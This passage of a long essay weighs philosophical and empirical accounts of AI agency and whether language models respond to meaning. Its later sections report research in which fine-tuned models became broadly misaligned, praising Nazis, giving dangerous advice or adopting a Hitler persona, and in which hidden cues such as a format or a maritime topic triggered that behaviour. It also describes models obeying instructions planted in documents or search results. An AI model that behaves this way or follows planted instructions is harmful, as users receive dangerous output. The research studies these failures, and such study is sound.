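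Causal control of this kind is one of List's three conditions for free will. The other two are intentional agency and alternative possibilities. He thinks a deterministic algorithm can have alternative possibilities. A complete description of the building's program, down to each binary operation, may leave only one possible next step. On a coarser description, the building has registered a shout and has people to protect, and it could either open the exits or ask a question first. On List's account, an agent's options are those that remain open at the coarser level. He does not think free will in this sense requires consciousness or implies moral responsibility.

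List does not extend free will to everything that can be described as choosing. One can describe a chess computer as picking the move that its scoring function rates highest, or as a device with a fixed rule for getting from each position to the next. One can describe a thermostat in the same two ways. Because the explanation without agency works and may be simpler, List thinks it would be an over-interpretation to treat either machine as making choices. The chess computer is the harder case because, as he says in a note, if nobody can state its rule without mentioning the scoring function, the rule arguably still describes the computer as choosing.

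He adds that an AI system might qualify if it were so complex that other explanations became practically infeasible. This cannot be enough by itself. Nobody can track every molecule in a storm, but attributing desires to the storm does not help forecasters predict it. The intentional explanation must also predict behaviour well, and critics doubt that it does for language models, which may give inconsistent answers to different prompts. List cites a reply by Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that a model might form beliefs because they help it predict text, and that whether it does is largely an empirical question.

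### Comparing agents with devices

An observer can calculate whether the intentional stance predicts better than its rivals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of hypothesis about a system. If it is a device, some rule leads directly from its inputs to its outputs. If it is an agent, it has a goal and usually does what best serves that goal. In the form of odds, their comparison is:

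P(agent | x, y) / P(device | x, y) = [P(agent) / P(device)] × [P(y | x, agent) / P(y | x, device)]

Here x is the series of inputs and y the series of outputs that the observer has seen. The left side is how many times more probable it is that the system is an agent than that it is a device. The first factor on the right gives the odds before the observer has seen anything, which Orseau and colleagues set to 1. The second factor compares how well the two kinds of hypothesis predicted the outputs. Both of its terms are weighted averages:

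P(y | x, agent) = Σ w(u) × P(y | x, u)

P(y | x, device) = Σ w(d) × P(y | x, d)

The first sum covers every goal u the observer considers. The weight w(u) is how plausible she finds u in advance, and P(y | x, u) is the probability that a system with that goal would produce those outputs. The second sum covers every device d in the same way.

The device hypothesis explains a falling stone much better than the agent hypothesis, because someone who says that the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "start heating if the room is too cold" is about as simple as the goal-based description "keep the room near the set temperature".

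Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. The only goals they considered were reaching one of the balloons. A device could respond only to its own last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which makes 24 situations and more than 10¹⁴ possible fixed rules. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report:

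| What the triangle did | Better hypothesis | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The roundabout route is still evidence of an agent, because that balloon was hard to reach and a device would have been unlikely to get there.

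The result can depend heavily on which kinds of agent the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When Orseau and colleagues assumed that agents could not change their goals, the odds were about a trillion to one in favour of a device. When they allowed for occasional changes, the odds were hundreds of trillions to one in favour of an agent. They also classified as a device a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall, but they had not included avoiding walls among the possible goals. The experimenter could steer the triangle through any series of moves, so the odds did not measure anything going on inside it.

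Even an observer who considers every possible hypothesis must decide how to weight agent and device explanations before the method gives a precise answer. One natural choice is to give a hypothesis the weight 2^(−ℓ) if it takes ℓ bits to write as a computer program. But a program that plans how to reach a goal also maps inputs to outputs, so it counts as a device too. Describing an agent as a device takes only the extra bits needed to write the planning procedure, so the agent hypothesis can gain no more than a fixed advantage, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices that take a long time to compute. They warn that everything may then look like an agent, and propose a handicap for agents to compensate.

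### Changing what actions lead to

A system can also produce a good result by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. No agent could have stopped the water better, but the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent, roughly, as something that would change its policy (its way of choosing what to do) if its actions had different effects.

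To test for this, an experimenter draws a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from one variable to another wherever changing the first, with everything else held fixed, changes the second. In the simplest example, a mouse starts on the middle one of three icy squares. D is the direction it chooses, X is where it ends up, and U is whether it gets cheese. The arrows run D → X → U. Each variable also has a mechanism that sets how it depends on the variable before it. The mechanism for D is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for X is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for U is where the cheese tends to be.

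In the paper's example, the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that tries to go right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and one that tries to go left gets it with probability 0.30. The table adds an invented case in which the mouse goes the way it intends only a quarter of the time:

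| Chance of going the intended way | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it tries right | Success if it tries left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that has learned the conditions will try to go right in the first and last rows and left in the other two. Changing the ice or the usual place of the cheese changes the mouse's policy, so the experimenter draws arrows to the policy from the mechanisms of X and U. A rock that someone slides to the right across the same ice might reach the cheese as often as the mouse does in the first row, but moving the cheese would not change the direction in which the rock sets off.

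If the experimenter changed the ice for only one trial, the mouse could not learn to adapt. She therefore changes it for every trial and waits until the mouse's behaviour has settled.

She can then find out what the mouse is adapting for. First, she supplies cheese wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means of getting cheese. Next, she makes the mouse end up in a random square whichever way it tries to go. If moving the cheese no longer affects its choice, it had been choosing for the sake of the result. A toy mouse that turned towards a magnet under the cheese would still turn towards it. Kenton and colleagues would classify the real mouse's D as a decision and U as the goal it serves, but they would not classify the toy's D as a decision.

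Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure identifies decisions and goals correctly, assuming that agents always choose optimally and change their policy only for a reason. A real mouse might keep turning towards the cheese out of habit for some time after this stopped helping it. A reader commenting on DeepMind's plain-language summary, *Discovering Agents*, also objected that people can change their whole policy in response to a single event, which makes it hard to separate mechanisms from the events they govern.

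The thermostat is an agent on the cybernetic view, but it fails this test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room got cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, they count the training process as an agent, but generally not the trained policy, because it no longer changes. Butlin does count the trained system as an agent, because what it learned still explains its behaviour.

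A language model can adapt even when its weights are fixed. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who treat adaptation as a matter of degree, point out that people can teach language models some things in a prompt. Suppose somebody tells the building's program that an electrician has wired the west exit backwards, so that the command "open" locks it. If the program then sends "lock" to open that exit, it has adapted to a change in what its actions do. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of AI agency on Kenton and colleagues' and describes that definition as functional, meaning that it does not concern what, if anything, a system experiences.

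### A machine that only looks things up

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that poses a problem for any behavioural test. It stores every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. After each remark, it finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. If the list is complete, the machine converses as well as a person, but it never works anything out, because the people who wrote the list have already done all the thinking.

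The intentional stance predicts this machine's answers as well as it predicts a person's. Orseau and colleagues' odds would also be the same for both, because they depend only on inputs and outputs. Their method can favour agency even in a system that merely reacts. Their examples include the network that proposes moves in the Go-playing program AlphaGo. It can play well without searching ahead, and "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of all its parameters.

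Testing for adaptation does not clearly exclude the machine either. If somebody tells it that smoke has filled the east stairs, the list contains a suitable reply. A long enough list could even imitate learning from experience. For example, a list for the mouse could include the entry "after twenty failures on the right, try left".

Defenders of the view can reply that nobody could build such a machine. Suppose the person speaks 20 times in the hour and could make any of 1,000 sensible remarks each time. The list would need 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ conversations, while the Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms. A machine of any realistic size has to use what different situations have in common. MacDermott and colleagues also announce a result that adaptation requires a system to have a causal model, which would connect its behaviour with what is inside it.

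This is a good defence of behaviour as evidence of agency, but not as a definition, since a definition should also give the right answer about machines that nobody will ever build. List's version of the view works better for such machines. Anyone who opened the machine and found the list of conversations would have another explanation for what it said. The machine also seems to lack causal control. A person's belief that there is a fire affects whether she leaves, what she shouts and whom she telephones. Nothing in the machine plays this role, because each conversation has its own place in the list. But an observer has to look inside the machine to find this out, and so cannot always rely on behaviour alone to find the best explanation.

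### Does agency depend on the observer's frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first making some choices about how to describe it. They call a set of such choices a reference frame. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, treat adaptation as a condition of its own, and argue that all four depend on the frame:

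- **Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of her surroundings. Similarly, one can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only the last few layers.
- **Source of action.** On Kenton and colleagues' method, whether a system originates its own action depends on which variables the graph includes.
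- **Goals.** A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° could have the goal of doing exactly that, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, which is adaptation in one sense. It always gives the same output for the same input, so in another sense it never adapts.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the second point with a thermometer. If the graph contains the blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its reading is correct, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If she instead leaves out the correctness of the reading, the thermometer becomes the goal.

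Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but there can still be facts about agency, just as there are facts about speed, which is also relative to a frame. A passenger in her seat is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track. Both are facts, and choosing a different frame changes neither. Similarly, once an experimenter has chosen her variables, her opinion does not affect the result that moving the cheese makes the mouse change direction but not the rock.

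The comparison is imperfect because physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and some quantities are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet defined their frames mathematically, so it is unclear whether anything about agency stays the same in all of them. The thermometer is an encouraging case, because its three graphs do not contradict each other. They describe different parts of one process, in which somebody designed a thermometer to give correct readings.

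Some frames are also better than others. Abel and colleagues note that any behaviour is consistent with a reward function that is zero everywhere, because a system that is indifferent to everything might do anything. But this hypothesis predicts poorly. If a triangle can move in four directions, indifference gives any particular series of ten moves a probability of (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. If each of those moves was the only best one for reaching a certain balloon, the hypothesis that the triangle has that goal gives the series a probability of 1/11, even if we assume beforehand that every error rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The rock's supposed goal does no better than indifference, since it adds nothing to what physics already predicts. Abel and colleagues suggest that explanatory power could be a principle for choosing between frames.

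Barandiaran and colleagues would dispute the first of the four claims, since they hold that a living thing establishes its own boundary. The choice of boundary matters a great deal for the building's program. The fixed numbers inside the model do not adapt, but the model together with its text record may, and the developers' training process does. These are different systems, so one can be an agent when another is not.

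Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on which actions and consequences are considered. MacDermott and colleagues imagine a Mr Jones who decides whether to turn on a sprinkler to make his grass greener. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a graph that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, but he may still be free to walk around his garden.

### Adapting without understanding messages

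The mouse learns about the ice by slipping on it, without anyone telling it. If adapting to consequences makes the mouse an agent, then agents do not have to understand messages.

Understanding messages allows much faster adaptation. Kenton and colleagues note that an experimenter can tell people what has changed, while the mouse may need many trials to learn it. A person who hears that there is smoke on the east stairs can choose another way out without trying them first. The keyword detector cannot use such information. If somebody rewired the locks so that its signal sealed the doors instead of opening them, the detector would still send that signal the next time anyone shouted "Fire!"

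## Whether language models respond to what text means

If someone tells the building's program that the command "open" now locks the west exit, the program may send "lock" instead. The program seems to respond to what the sentence means, but it might be responding to a pattern of words that usually goes with that meaning, much as an image classifier may respond to a pattern of pixels that usually goes with crumpled shirts.

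Experimenters can distinguish these possibilities in three ways. They can reword a text without changing its meaning and see whether the response stays the same. They can keep the wording, change the meaning, and see whether the response changes. Or they can leave the text unchanged, alter a state inside the model that seems to carry the meaning, and see whether the output changes to match.

### The same meaning in different words

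The keyword detector would fail the first test, because it would leave the doors locked if someone shouted "The kitchen's burning!" Language models do much better, though rewording affects them too. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) tested two small models on multiple-choice science questions, in the original wording and in a paraphrase. Accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points lower on the paraphrased questions. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fell from 90% to 84% on the easier questions.

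A model that had only memorised the questions as strings of characters would have fallen much further, to about 25% if it had to guess among four options. But the drop in accuracy may understate how often the wording mattered. Out of 300 questions, Qwen answered about 270 correctly in the original wording and 252 in the paraphrase. At least 18 answers must have gone from right to wrong, and more may have, offset by others that went from wrong to right. On the other hand, another small model wrote the paraphrases, and some may have changed the question.

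According to *RoParQ* (2025), larger models are typically more consistent across paraphrases, though gaps remain. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing changed models' accuracy but largely preserved their ranking. Models that owed their high scores to memorised wording should have dropped in the ranking, so this is modest evidence that the better models aren't just better at remembering sentences.

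It is less clear why particular paraphrases cause mistakes. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) compared paraphrases of simple factual questions that caused a small model to make mistakes with paraphrases that did not. The two groups were similar in length and grammatical complexity, so those features do not explain the mistakes.

Order matters too, even for models that reason step by step before answering. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) gave such models lists of logical conditions and asked whether all of them could be true together. The order of the conditions doesn't affect the correct answer, but shuffling them significantly changed the models' accuracy on every type of problem. For one type, shuffling helped, perhaps because it separated related conditions that had formed a misleading pattern. This is an effect of form, but it doesn't show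 that the models ignored the content, since a person working through a long list would probably also do better with some orders than with others.

In 2024, *GSM-Symbolic* reported that adding an irrelevant clause to school arithmetic problems lowered language models' scores. For example, a problem might say that 40 people left by the west exit and 25 by the east exit, and that five of them wore hats. A model that subtracts the five is responding to the presence of a number, not to what the clause says about it. Developers have since replaced the models in that study, so its scores are not good evidence about current ones. Models from 2026 still mishandle irrelevant remarks when they edit documents, but that mistake is about whom the remarks are for.

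Translation is a more drastic change, since it can replace every character while keeping the meaning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku model as it read the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese. They described this activity in terms of "features", patterns that often correspond to something a person can name, such as a word, a topic or a step in reasoning. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions of a paragraph by the number active in either. If a paragraph activated 100 features in English and 100 in French, and 60 of these were the same, the overlap would be 60/140, or about 0.43.

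The model processes text through many layers in sequence. The first and last layers mostly used features specific to one language, while the middle layers shared more features across languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts. An English sentence and its Chinese translation have almost no characters in common, so the shared features must reflect something other than spelling.

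### The same words with a different meaning

The same words can mean different things in different contexts, as when an actor shouts "Fire!" on stage. For a language model, the context is usually more text, so an experimenter who changes the context also changes the input and can keep only part of it the same.

Jan Betley and colleagues included a control of this kind in a 2025 study. They trained models on examples in which a user asks for help with programming and the assistant supplies code with security flaws, unasked and without warning. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. In the control, the assistant supplied the same flawed code, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. Models trained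 on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives the same account of the result.

Both sets of examples used the same code, so the code alone can't explain the difference. The request changed what the assistant was doing, from harming the user to helping a teacher. Betley and colleagues suggested that the control had no broad effect because one can explain the assistant's behaviour there without assuming malicious intentions.

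A later experiment makes this less convincing. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the same control examples and asked it eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. It gave almost no misaligned answers. They then put the same questions inside a request that resembled the training examples and mentioned preparing materials for a class and a legitimate purpose. On average, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, even though the request also said that the answer would contain no intentional errors. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both prompts. In GPT-4o, an older model, the rate was only 0.3% with the classroom request. The innocent explanation in the training examples therefore did not always prevent the bad behaviour. In GPT-4.1, it seems to have confined that behaviour to similar prompts.

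In other experiments, Dubiński and colleagues mixed bad examples with harmless ones and found that different cues brought the bad behaviour back:

- **A format.** After training in which 90% of the examples contained insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When an instruction told it to write its answer as a string in the programming language Python, the rate was 25.0%.
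- **A subject.** After training in which 20% of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip. For someone bored on a fishing trip, the rate was 8.7%. Asking how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry" brought it to 4.3%.

The first cue has more to do with form than with meaning. The second is different because "maritime industry" doesn't look like a fish recipe, so the model had to connect them through their subject, or at least through the relations between words that it learned from text. But a connection to the sea is not a reason to give someone bad advice, so a system can be sensitive to what a text is about without responding to reasons. Dubiński and colleagues describe their setup as small-scale and artificial, and the triggers came from deliberately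 unusual training.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) controlled the wording more closely in *Inoculation Prompting*. They again trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, but in each version of the training they placed the same instruction before every example. One instruction stated that the model wrote code for users and that this code often had a subtle error. A placebo had the same opening and closing sentences, but its middle stated only that users often asked for code. The first instruction prevented much of the broader misalignment, while the placebo did not. An instruction that simply called the model a "malicious, evil assistant" also worked, though it shared few words with the first.

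This is stronger evidence of sensitivity to meaning than the classroom control, because similar wording had different effects and quite different wording had similar effects. Tan and colleagues suggest that when an instruction makes bad behaviour more likely, the examples are less surprising to the model, so training changes its general character less.

Instructions with opposite meanings can have similar effects. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without that instruction, most of the trained models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. But some did so at substantial rates when told never to adopt any unexpected characters, if the question was in the same format as in training. A person who understood the second instruction would not respond to it by doing what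 the first one asked. The results varied widely between training runs, and with a different training instruction, only very similar prompts made the models answer as Hitler.

An experimenter can also keep the text the same and change what the model has learned about it. Tan and colleagues trained a small model to answer in capital letters when its instruction was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then used instructions that depended on this association to limit what the model picked up from further training. The instructions worked only if the model had learned the association first.

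The characters in the instruction therefore don't explain its effect by themselves. But the effect may be only conditioning, which Grice thought was not enough for nonnatural meaning.

### Changing the states inside a model

Tests of inputs and outputs can't distinguish a system that works out its answers from Block's machine, which looks them up. Studying the internal states can, but finding a state that goes with a certain meaning doesn't show that the system uses it. Suppose an engineer notices that a number inside the building's program rises whenever the program reads about a fire, in any language. The number may help to open the exits, or nothing else in the program may use it. If she lowers the number without changing the text, and the program no longer opens the exits, the number influenced what the program did.

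Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with a request for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found separate groups of features for the operation (finding an opposite), the word to apply it to, and the language of the answer. They then replaced one group at a time:

- When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the request.
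- When they replaced the features for the size of "small" with features for the heat of "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot" in that language.
- When they replaced the features that tracked the language, it gave the same answer in another language.

The features for synonyms and heat came from English prompts, yet they also worked in French and Chinese. This would be hard to explain if the model had stored a separate rule for each language. But the replacement features for synonyms had to be about six times their strength in the prompt they came from, so the experiment may have put the model into a state it would never reach by itself.

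The same study found shared features for arithmetic. One was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, such as 36 and 59. It was also active when the model was about to complete the date in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model seemed to be adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, to get 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the model gave the date as 1998. The model was therefore using a similar calculation for sums and citations, though the two kinds of text have very different forms.

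These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They also found that English was in some respects the model's default language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that shared representations also form in models trained without English or any other dominant language, and that changing a small set of features in the final layers could change the output language.

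Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested several later Claude models more systematically in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word or word piece in a model's vocabulary, they estimated which change in the model's internal state would, on average, make the model more likely to produce that word later. They could use the resulting directions, one for each word, to list the words a model was disposed to produce and to exchange one concept for another.

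In one test, the model had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in neither the sentence nor the answer, but the model's internal state had a large value along the direction for "spider". The experimenters exchanged this value with the one along the direction for "ant" and left the rest of the state as it was. For example, if the values had been 3 for "spider" and 0.2 for "ant", they would have become 0.2 and 3. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

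After the exchange, the model gave the number of legs that an ant has. It would have been less surprising if the model had written "ant", because the method identifies directions by the words they make more likely. Gurnee and colleagues considered whether the direction for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8". They found that exchanging the animals took effect earlier in the model than exchanging the answers, which suggests that the model first identified the animal and then used it to find the number.

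On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, an exchange of this kind produced the appropriate new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. In another test, the researchers replaced one country, month, animal or number with another across 16 kinds of question. For example, when "China" replaced "France", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. This worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. Most failures occurred when the original concept had been only weakly active, so the model may have represented it in some other way or may not have used it.

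An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows why a correlation isn't enough. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked which language a passage was in, the model answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The representation of "Spanish" had been about equally active in all three tasks, so anyone who had only recorded its activity would have concluded that the model used it the same way in each.

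A person follows the grammar of her own language without thinking about which language it is, but she needs to know which language it is to name a famous author who wrote in it. Whether a model responds to the meaning of a text may likewise depend on the task, even when the text is the same.

### Whom a message is for

To understand a message, a person has to recognise whom it addresses as well as what its words mean. A translator who comes to the sentence "Burn this letter" translates it and doesn't burn the letter, because the writer was not addressing her. A theatregoer stays in her seat for much the same reason when an actor shouts "Fire!" on stage.

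A language model has fewer clues, because the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document the user has supplied usually reach it as a single stream of tokens. Markers may show where each part begins and ends, but if they are missing, the model has to rely on wording and layout to tell the parts apart.

*Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested 20 models on this problem. In each of 300 examples, a user asks the model to edit some text, pastes it and then adds a casual remark that is not part of it. In one example, the user pasted a technical question and added "I barely slept last night". One model included the remark in its edit, writing that the author couldn't decide "after a sleepless night" whether an approach was justified.

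Panthi and colleagues measured how often this happened by comparing each edited text with the one the model produced without the remark. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the remark or its meaning appeared in the edited text. It covers the three frontier models in the study and the models with the lowest and highest rates in the first column.

| Model | Remark on the next line | After a blank line | Markers around the pasted text | Markers and an instruction to leave out text outside them | Remark that suits the text, on the next line |
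|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 32.0 | 36.7 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3 | 32.3 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 64.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7 | 11.7 | 7.3 | 0.3 | 25.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 66.7 | 72.3 | 35.3 | 0.3 | 60.0 |

Markers significantly helped 19 of the 20 models, but a blank line did not significantly help any of them. The last column covers remarks that a human editor might also mistake for part of the text, such as a code comment typed below some code. The mistakes with casual remarks are harder to excuse, since few editors would add a user's mention of a bad night to his technical question.

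The model that rewrote this remark had clearly processed its content, since it put the remark into other words and fitted them into a sentence. But it misunderstood what the user was doing with the remark. So a model can paraphrase accurately and still mistake something the user says for something the user wants edited. The ability to tell these apart also doesn't simply improve with size, since a small model has the lowest rate in the first column.

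Models also make the opposite mistake and sometimes obey text they were only asked to read. Panthi and colleagues describe several ways developers try to prevent this, including using separate channels for instructions and material to be read, and training models to rank sources by authority. These measures help, but even clear boundaries don't always work, because the wording of a passage can outweigh the markers that show where it came from.

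When a model obeys an instruction in a document that wasn't meant for it, the mistake counts against the claim that models reliably recognise whom an instruction is for. It isn't good evidence that models don't understand messages at all, because obeying a sentence one has never seen before takes considerable sensitivity to what it says. The keyword detector never makes this mistake because it can't follow the instructions in a document.

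People can also follow commands that they should ignore. In the game Simon Says, players should obey a command only if the leader first says "Simon says", but they regularly obey commands without it. People also find it hard not to think about something when they are told not to. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in Claude models. When they told a model to ignore a concept while it copied an unrelated sentence, the concept was active more often than when they didn't mention it, but less often than when they told the model to think about it.

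The comparison with people is limited. A player in Simon Says knows the rule, usually sees her mistake as soon as she makes it, and is acting under time pressure. A translator without that pressure hardly ever obeys a letter she is translating. On the other hand, people can usually see or hear who is speaking. If they read a transcript of several conversations with the speakers' names removed, they would probably confuse requests with quotations more often.

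Some of the models' mistakes therefore come from the way they receive text. Missing markers don't explain all of the mistakes, since GPT-5.6-sol still included the remark in 11.7% of cases when markers separated it from the text. The rate fell to zero when an instruction also told the model to leave out anything outside the markers. So the model could use the markers, but did not always do so without being told what they were for.

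Models may also register where a text comes from without saying so. Gurnee and colleagues found internal signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised some suspicious search results as an attempt to slip it instructions. This was a single example, however, and a model that recognises such an attempt may still follow the instructions.

### Degrees of sensitivity and original meaning

In all of these experiments, sensitivity to meaning comes in degrees. A model may keep its answer under most paraphrases but change it under others, or use a concept to answer one question but not another. This counts against the view that any system either responds to meaning or responds only to form. The keyword detector responds almost entirely to form, but many language models fall between it and a careful human reader, and their position depends on the task.

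Someone who thinks that responding to meaning differs in kind from responding mechanically can reply that these experiments measure the wrong thing. The man in Searle's Chinese room could follow rules that gave the same answers to different wordings of a question. The rules might also have him write down an intermediate symbol that people outside would translate as "spider". If somebody replaced it with the symbol for "ant", his final answer would change from 8 to 6, and he still wouldn't know that any of the symbols were about animals. So successfully swapping a model's internal states shows that they are organised in a way that fits their supposed meanings, but not that they have those meanings independently of the people who interpret them.

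Dennett's vending machine shows why further experiments of the same kind wouldn't help. An experimenter who altered the state that detects coins would get the same results in the United States and in Panama, although the state means something different in each. If a state's meaning depends partly on its history or surroundings, she can't discover that meaning by examining only the machine and its responses.

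She could also investigate the history, for example by rewarding one model for correct answers and another for confident ones, then checking whether different internal states came to control what they wrote. This would be evidence about what functions the states had acquired. It would not settle whether having such a function is enough for original meaning, and Dretske and Searle would disagree about that even if they agreed about every result.

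The same is true of people. If a neuroscientist replaced the state for "spider" in someone's brain with the one for "ant", and the person then answered 6 legs instead of 8, this would show that the altered state helped produce the answer, but not that the state had its meaning by itself. Most people would believe that it did, but for reasons other than this experiment.

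## How infants and adults recognise agents

People judge whether something is an agent by how it moves and responds, and rarely by examining its brain. They start doing so in infancy. Psychologists have identified several of these cues by showing people simple things that have some features of an agent and lack others. Most of these things were not agents, which is a reason to ask how reliable the cues are as evidence of agency.

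### Movement, goals and timely responses

In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving. As Freire and colleagues recount, viewers saw a social scene with pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. The shapes had no faces or limbs, so their movements must have prompted this interpretation.

Infants also notice whether a movement is a sensible way to reach something. In 1995, György Gergely and colleagues showed 12-month-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large one. They then removed the barrier. The infants looked longer when the small circle jumped again than when it went straight to the large one, although they had seen the jump before. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so they seem to have expected the circle to take the efficient route.

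Another cue is contingent response, in which a thing reacts promptly to someone's actions at a distance. *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds* (Tauzin and Gergely, 2021) describes John Watson's 1972 experiment with two-month-olds, whose head movements controlled a toy hanging above the crib. The infants moved their heads more and began to coo and smile at the toy, while infants whose toy moved independently of them did not. In 1998, Susan Johnson, Virginia Slaughter and Susan Carey showed 12-month-olds an unfamiliar furry object that turned towards one of two targets. The infants tended to look the same way if the object had a face, or if it had earlier responded to their sounds and movements.

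The cues infants use to recognise agents can mislead them. In *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, six-month-olds seemed to treat a mechanical claw as an agent if it had thwarted somebody by closing a box, but not if it had helped. They may have been responding to the slam of the box rather than to the harm. If they were responding to the harm, they were using a poor test, since a thing can do good or harm without being an agent.

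Evolution may have favoured a habit of seeing agents where there are none. The psychologist Justin Barrett argued that mistaking a windblown bush for a predator is much less harmful than mistaking a predator for a windblown bush. Suppose that running away does an animal 1 unit of harm, and staying does 100 if the bush hides a predator. Running is better whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. If the chance is 2%, an animal that always runs will be wrong 98 times in 100 and still do better than one that always stays. So the usefulness of the habit is not evidence that the judgements it produces are usually true.

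### Infants watching an exchange of signals

Tauzin and Gergely (2018) proposed a more specific cue, variation in the signals that agents exchange. A receiver learns nothing new from a signal she could have predicted exactly, so agents have to vary their signals to inform each other. In *Communicative mind-reading in preverbal infants*, they tested whether 13-month-olds are sensitive to this variation. Each of the three experiments had 40 infants, split equally between two conditions.

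The infants watched an animation of two unfamiliar shapes. One arrived pushing a ball and stopped beside the other, and the two took turns producing three-tone sequences. In the variable condition, each reply repeated the first tone of the previous sequence, repeated the second tone half the time and always changed the third. In the identical condition, every sequence was the same. After the exchange, the first shape put its ball in one of two boxes.

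In the test, the first shape hid its ball and left. While it was away, the ball jumped into the other box in view of the second shape. The first shape returned, exchanged tones with the second and went to one of the boxes. If the infants thought the second shape had told the first where the ball was, they should have been surprised to see the first go to the empty box. In the other two experiments, the ball jumped out and back into the same box. In the last one, the shapes did not exchange tones after the first returned. The table gives the average looking times in seconds.

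| What happened in the test | Signals | Went to the box with the ball | Went to the empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball changed boxes, then an exchange | Variable | 10.9 | 16.9 |
| | Identical | 16.8 | 12.3 |
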